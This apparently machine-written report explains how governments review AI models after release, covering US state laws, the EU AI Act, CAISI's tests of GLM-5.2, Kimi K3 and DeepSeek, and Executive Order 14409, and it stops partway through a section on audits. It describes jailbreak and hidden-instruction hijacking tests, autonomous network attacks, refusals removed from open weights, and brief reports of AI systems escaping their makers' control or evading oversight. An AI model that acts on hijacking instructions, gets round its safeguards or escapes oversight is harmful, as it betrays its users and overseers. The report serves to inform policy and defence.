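# How Governments Review AI Systems After Release

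## What review after release means and who carries it out

In a post-deployment review, a government or someone acting on its behalf examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is already on the market or in use. Officials can test the system, require reports from its developer, inspect the developer's records and premises, or open an investigation after something goes wrong. The developer is the company that trains the model, which is the software at the core of the system and learns its abilities from data. The deployer uses the model in a product or service, and might be a hospital, a bank or the developer itself.

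Much of the law is new, and most of the new law concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Older safety statutes also apply to AI that steers a car or reads a medical scan, and regulators in those fields were checking products in use long before companies sold chatbots.

Governments can also test a model before release. Testers can then warn the developer of a dangerous ability before any customer has access, and where the law requires approval, officials can keep the model off the market. But testers at that stage have to guess how people will use the model. After release, investigators can work from logs, complaints and accidents, but harm may already have happened, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In the United States, the current federal scheme for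 pre-release testing, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is voluntary and stops short of licensing, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Why a model needs a second look

A test result applies only to the version of a model that was tested, with the tools and instructions it had at the time, and any of these can change the week after launch. For example, a model that could only answer in text can delete files once a deployer connects it to a company's file system, even though its parameters are the same. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can improve a skill or weaken the refusals that the developer trained in. Uses also change over time, so a general assistant may end up sorting patients by urgency even though nobody tested it for that.

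In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that certifying a model at a single moment fails for systems that change between measurements. They propose that a standards body instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring. Their policy essay reports no experiment, but Nguyen has run AI work at the National Security Agency and Tabassi at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. They also concede that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled, which weakens review both before and after release.

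California's main statute on frontier models, reproduced in the document archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The largest developers must also describe how they decide when a modification is substantial enough, so each sets its own threshold. A deployer that only connects the model to new tools does not have to publish a report under the statute.

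Other failures are too rare for a test to catch. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every million conversations, at random. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If the public then holds 50 million conversations a day, it will happen about 50 times a day. Real failures tend to cluster around particular kinds of request, so a tester's chance of finding one is much higher than this if they know which kinds to try, and lower if they don't.

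*AI-IRS*, guidance on AI incidents from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), assumes that incidents are inevitable. It therefore pairs preventive controls with "detective" ones, which are meant to limit the damage once something has gone wrong. The institute considers ordinary procedures for computer incidents inadequate for AI, partly because nobody can observe why an AI system made a decision. An operator who cannot tell how far a fault extends may have to shut everything down.

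### Where release begins

Not every model has a launch date that neatly separates testing from review, though the statutes try to set one. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outsider use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes giving the model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation, as well as a developer's use of the model inside the company.

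Yet a model can do a good deal before release. Employees may have it write code or run experiments with access to the company's own systems. A developer may also test an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps without waiting for a person, by connecting it to the live internet. That agent can send messages, fill in forms and change data on strangers' websites before anyone outside the company can buy it. NIST has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which normally come before launch.

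Lawmakers have responded by imposing some duties once a model exists, whether or not it is sold. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The largest developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, on a form that records whether internal use was involved. Review after release, as the term is used here, therefore includes review of models that have not been released to the public.

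Staged launches make it even harder to tell when a model has been released. Suppose a developer gives a new model to a dozen infrastructure companies, which use it to find security holes in their own networks and send back comments. California's definition counts this as deployment if the main purpose is for the companies to use the model, but not if it is to evaluate the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, adds "researching" to the exempt purposes, which gives developers slightly more room to call an early release a trial.

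### The federal reporting rule of 2024

For about a year, companies had to report some of this information to the US government. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use" models. These were models with a broad range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

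Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" on their training plans, the security of their model weights (the parameters that training produces) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to disclose those clusters. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition of which models were covered, the reporting requirement applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

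The requirement took effect at the end of January 2024. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had by then agreed on categories of safety test but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The order shared this emphasis. It mentioned "post-deployment performance monitoring" among its principles, but did not require companies to report what a model had done once people were using it.

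President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148. The remaining federal review was voluntary. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not cover other frontier companies. They also did not provide for making the results public.

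### Which developers the laws cover

DLA Piper (2025) notes that California reused the order's 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53 after the order ended, and New York and Illinois followed. In all three states, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer.

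A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. In California, only large ones must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and send the state their summaries on internal use. The other two states make a similar distinction.

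The wording varies a little between states. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The bill that legislators first passed also had a test based on the cost of computation, which the final act drops, so accounts from 2025 can be out of date on this point. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that, in practice, the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever its offices are.

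Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations when Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026, though the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Computation is an imperfect measure of ability, however. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. California encourages developers to report critical safety incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

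The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. Providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train have extra duties because the act classes these models as having systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The threshold does not depend on the company's revenue or location. The act covers providers that place models on the EU market even if they are established elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

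Early in 2027, a hypothetical developer in Montreal trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, and sells access in Europe and across the United States. The total of 7 × 10²⁵ is seven times the European threshold, so the firm must meet the EU's duties for systemic risk. It has no duties under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and would have none even if its revenue were $50 billion.

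That autumn the firm starts another round of training, planned at 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which will bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. It is now a frontier developer in all three states. California's and New York's definitions cover training that a company has begun and the computing power it plans to use, so the firm should not wait for the round to finish. Its 2026 revenue of $300 million is too low to make it a large frontier developer. Revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, and the firm becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. If a conglomerate with $10 billion in sales had owned the firm all along, the firm would have been a large frontier developer from the day it crossed the computing threshold.

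### When the laws apply

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to ZwillGen. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the engrossed version of the Illinois bill, however, the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor begin only in 2028.

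The EU's timetable is more complicated. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement started on 2 August 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Separate rules cover high-risk systems, which the act defines by what they do rather than by how much computation went into them. These include AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) and AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate (Annex I).

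The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to systems covered by Annex III and a year later to those covered by Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The European Parliament counted one such standard published by October 2026. A company that sells software for screening job applicants in the EU does not have to meet the act's high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027.

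### The reviewing bodies

No country has a single agency for all of this. In the United States, a federal testing centre, regulators of particular products, and state offices share the work. The testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST; "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. It took its present name in 2026.

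| Body | Legal basis | Start |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary agreements with developers | November 2023, under its first name |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (US, cars) | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | 1966 |
| Food and Drug Administration (US, medical devices) | Medical Device Amendments | 1976 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
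| New York Department of Financial Services, through a new office | RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general | SB 315 | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Model duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute of its own; voluntary access | November 2023 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | 15 August 2023 |
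| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 |

The state bodies are two emergency agencies and a financial regulator, none of which was created to study software. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to pay for the state's new office.

CAISI has the expertise to review models but depends on developers for access to closed ones. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers grant this access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. More developers have agreed since 2025. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover assessment after deployment as well as testing before it. The centre can assess open-weight models without an agreement, and has done so with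 GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

CAISSI's mandate also has competing aims. NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says its tasks include leading evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

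It has also become uncertain who directs the centre. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

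## Government testing of models already in use

CAISSI tests a released model in much the same way as an unreleased one. Its staff give the model sets of problems, known as benchmarks, and count how many it solves. They also try to get it to do things that its developer meant it to refuse. The evaluations below, which the centre ran when it was still called CAISI, do not draw on users' conversations or on accidents, so they can show what a released model can do and how easily someone could misuse it, but not how often people misuse it.

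### How testers get access

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls, so a thorough test needs the developer's help. CAISI signed its newest agreements with developers in May 2026 and had already renegotiated its older ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing".

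NIST's announcement does not define the "post-deployment assessment" that the agreements allow. It gives only a combined total of more than 40 evaluations, including some that tested unreleased models, so outsiders cannot tell how many tested models already in use.

According to NIST, developers frequently provide the centre with versions of a model that have reduced safeguards or none. Testers want these versions because a model may be able to do something it refuses to do. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a developer can switch them off for a particular customer. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the model itself. When CAISI compared American models with a Chinese one in July 2026, it measured the American models' abilities with the screening programs off. It then tested safeguards on the versions available to the public.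 Without a developer's cooperation, it could have run only the safeguard tests.

Governments can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI did not use Z.ai's own service, and it warns that results there might differ, especially on tests of safeguards.

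The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while it was in use but before anybody could download it. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the two bodies ran only a selection of their tests.

### Checking a developer's own figures

Governments can use tests to check what a company has published about its own product. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported scores that put its open-weight model V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about eight months behind.

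The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. A model's training data may include public problems or close copies of them. A developer can also choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

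To turn nine scores into one, the centre borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fits θ and δ to the observed successes and failures, then sets the scale so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI calculates the lag in months by looking up when American models were at V4 Pro's level.

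The formula gives each model a single level of ability, so it would misdescribe a model that was excellent at hacking but poor at chemistry. In its later reports, CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for hacking.

### What the GLM-5.2 test found

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment a month later. The centre judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability matched that of an American model from December 2025, and its hacking ability that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. Some of the scores, in per cent:

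| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
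| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking requests that CAISI wrote. It still refused most of them when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. But it never refused when testers asked it to carry out ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a criminal purpose, so an attacker who left out the motive would get help.

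GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The benchmark scores compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer scores as high as an equally detailed correct one. The result shows that the model's refusals are weak, but it does not show how much its answers would actually help a would-be attacker.

Testers also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models.

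CAISI itself cautions that all the safeguard figures measure only how hard it is to misuse the model by prompting. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can remove the refusals altogether.

### Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrates on hacking. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4%, so a difference of a few points between models may not mean much. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target machine. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

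The testers also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real network in some ways, since nobody was defending it and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The safeguards on the hosted model did not stop it from attempting any of this.

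The institutes published on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to be released. That gave network defenders a short warning, but neither institute had the power to make Moonshot delay the release.

### What happens to the results

An American developer does not have to act on a bad result from CAISI either. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", and the company can keep selling the model unchanged. The government has other ways to act against a released model. In June 2026 it limited access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

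CAISI shares results with other parts of government. Specialists from other agencies take part in evaluations and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also provide for testing in classified settings.

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order. Gil (2026) repeats this in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* and adds that the centre was expected to keep evaluating models internally. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction.

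Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, acted on the report. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces a letter of 30 June asking Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In November the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

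NIST has continued to publish model assessments since the June instruction. It lists assessments of GLM-5.2, its successor GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3, along with guidance on testing methods. All three models are Chinese. The assessments may have continued because the president's AI Action Plan directs NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as NIST noted when it released an earlier one. NIST lists no evaluation from the same months devoted to an American model, though the GLM-5.2 report includes scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison.

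### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It put three agencies in charge of a new testing scheme: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order gave them 60 days. They must consult several offices, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. Gil reports that some officials thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group.

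The agencies had to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then consults others and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order describes a voluntary framework for covered models. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early. An earlier draft reportedly provided for a 90-day review window. The final text allows up to 30 days before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 May and to everyone on 1 June, the government's access could begin on 1 April, two months before the public's.

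The framework section provides for nothing after that. If the developer retrains the model in July, or connects it to tools that let it act on other computers, the order does not call for another test or a notice to the government. The classified measurements are not limited to unreleased models, so the NSA could test one already on sale, but the order does not specify when it would do so. The order also covers only hacking, so a model found after launch to be good at designing pathogens would not become a covered model on that ground.

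Other parts of the order do cover the period after release, but they focus on users and defenders. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### The unpublished framework

The 60-day period ended on 1 August. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, the White House went through the framework with staff from large technology companies. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the public still had not seen it.

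Three people familiar with the White House's AI vetting policy leaked some of its contents, saying that the vetting would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

CAISI's measurements offer some support for that exemption, because the open models it tested were less capable than the best closed ones. A voluntary American scheme would also have little influence over developers in Beijing. But in hacking, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind, so an ability that Anthropic sold with safeguards in February was available to anyone without them in June. Early access is also most useful for open-weight models, because their release cannot be undone. The government could easily reach an American company that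 was about to publish the weights of a powerful model, but on this account the framework would leave that company out.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies to obtain the documents, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

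Also in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and practise "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press reported that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did.

### Is the secrecy justified?

The Journal's sources linked the pause in publication to concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a reasonable ground for classifying some of what testers learn. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions, and a published list of the prompts that defeat its safeguards certainly would. Developers also have property to protect, since a version of a frontier model without safeguards would be valuable to a thief. The order provides for confidentiality,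 protection of intellectual property and measures against untrustworthy insiders.

The same reasons apply less clearly to scores. After June, CAISI kept publishing figures for hacking ability, including figures for American models with their screening programs off, and withheld the parts that could do harm or spoil a test, such as its biological questions. It could report on an American model in the same way. Budd argues in the letter that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe products. A company choosing between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 needs that help as much as one considering GLM-5.2.

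The danger of misuse also does not explain why the framework itself is secret, since the framework is a set of procedures and the order that called for it is public. Until the White House publishes the text, outsiders cannot check whether it provides for testing models after release.

### The case for keeping it voluntary

In the order's opening section, Trump rejects "overly burdensome regulation". NIST gives a more practical reason for informal agreements, saying they are flexible enough to keep up with a fast-moving technology. Five of the largest American developers have entered into these agreements. One of them, OpenAI, has publicly called for CAISI to be strengthened.

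Because testing is voluntary, a company whose latest update has made its model more dangerous can legally refuse to let testers back, and it has the least reason to invite them. CAISI could then test the public version, as any customer can, but not the version without safeguards. Several bills in Congress would make some testing compulsory.

### Who directs the centre

The White House was involved in running the centre before the plan to move its senior staff. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with the department, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in October. A White House official justified the planned move by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and a need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

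Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that weakened agencies and an openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight of AI. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to the president's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

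So far, the evidence of political direction concerns which results are published and who runs the centre, not the results themselves. CAISI has published findings that did not favour American companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. But both findings are about Chinese models. With nothing published on American models alone, outsiders have no comparable way to tell whether officials have softened a report on one of them.

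The centre is also badly placed to resist pressure. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April its new director, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days before being pushed out, according to Axios. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was acting director.

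## Routine reports, outside audits and whistleblowers

Governments test only a few models themselves, so much of what they know about AI in use comes from the companies that make it. Several laws now require the largest developers to describe how they manage their models' risks, at regular intervals and whenever they release something new. These duties are separate from the duty to report incidents.

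### Safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Most major developers wrote one before any law required it. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Typically the developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, promises to test for it, and states what it will do if a model has it.

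The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made this practice compulsory for large developers, whose frameworks must cover ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The law lets developers set their own thresholds, which can be undemanding, but it requires them to keep the promises they publish.

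Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anyone can read the framework, except for passages that developers redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must explain their redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Similar requirements begin in New York in 2027 and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), in Illinois in 2028.

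### Transparency reports and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a model. The report gives basic facts about the model, such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. They can put all this in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model.

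The public does not see the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to the state. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. Developers in California report every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and notify the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins, the state agency has to agree to a different schedule.

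The summaries deal with risk, so a developer does not have to disclose how much of its research AI is doing. A company could report a low risk of catastrophe for four quarters in a row while the share of its experiments designed by AI rose from a tenth to a half. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would make companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models.

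The proposal came while the White House's Super Intelligence Force was still working out how the government should deal with developers. People other than advocates are also concerned about AI that builds AI. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, lists it among the problems that California still has to address. They warn that abilities could advance explosively if AI came to do all the research. A government that learned of the change only from the next model's transparency report would have little time to respond.

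### Reports in the European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must keep a safety framework and assess it at least every 12 months. They must also give the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026).

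The code also requires a model report, in which the developer describes the model, explains why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, and documents its tests, safeguards and any outside evaluations. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the case for the model's safety, such as a new jailbreak that defeats its safeguards. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model and its circumstances have not changed. These update rules go further than California's law, under which an unmodified model never needs a second transparency report. But the public gets less, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

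Article 72 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to plan how they will collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. They must use this data to check that the system still meets the act's requirements. A company that sells software for screening job applicants might plan to collect rejection rates for men and women from the employers who use it. The plan is part of the system's technical documentation, which national authorities can demand but the public cannot. For that company, the duty has been postponed to December 2027.

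### How openly developers change their promises

A published framework is useful to a regulator only if the regulator can tell when it has changed. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

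Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes that Zhu could check. Developers did not specifically mention 252 of the 392 material changes in those eight revisions, or 64%. For many of the 252, they gave only a general hint, such as saying that they had made their safeguard requirements less prescriptive. In 30% of cases they gave no hint at all. Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers also left weakenings unmentioned more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52%.

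For example, one Google DeepMind threshold for AI that speeds up AI research originally referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" and later only to acceleration from "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

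Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU code requires a developer to list each change. A developer can give general reasons for a revision and leave readers to find the details by comparing two long documents. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. The share of unmentioned changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made any difference.

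The percentages are also approximate. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputes, while Claude models did the first round of coding and the checks, so no second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a vague hint counted as an announcement. Counting by section of the document instead of by individual commitment lowers the 64% figure to 49%. The finding that most changes weaken commitments is more reliable, since it held when other models recoded a sample and when Zhu left out any one company.

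xAI published no account at all of its four revisions, one of which came in June 2026, after SB 53 took effect, and made 44 material changes. That does not by itself show a breach. The law demands a justification only from large frontier developers, and when the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted them in January 2026, OpenAI was the only one publicly known.

Zhu's study measures how openly companies change their promises, but there is much less evidence on whether they keep them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outsiders had done little to assess compliance, partly because little information was public and there were no standardised external audits.

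### Illinois's audit requirement

California and New York make it illegal for a large developer to misstate how well it follows its framework, but neither state has a clear mechanism yet for verifying compliance, according to the law firm Akerman. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in its original RAISE Act, then dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

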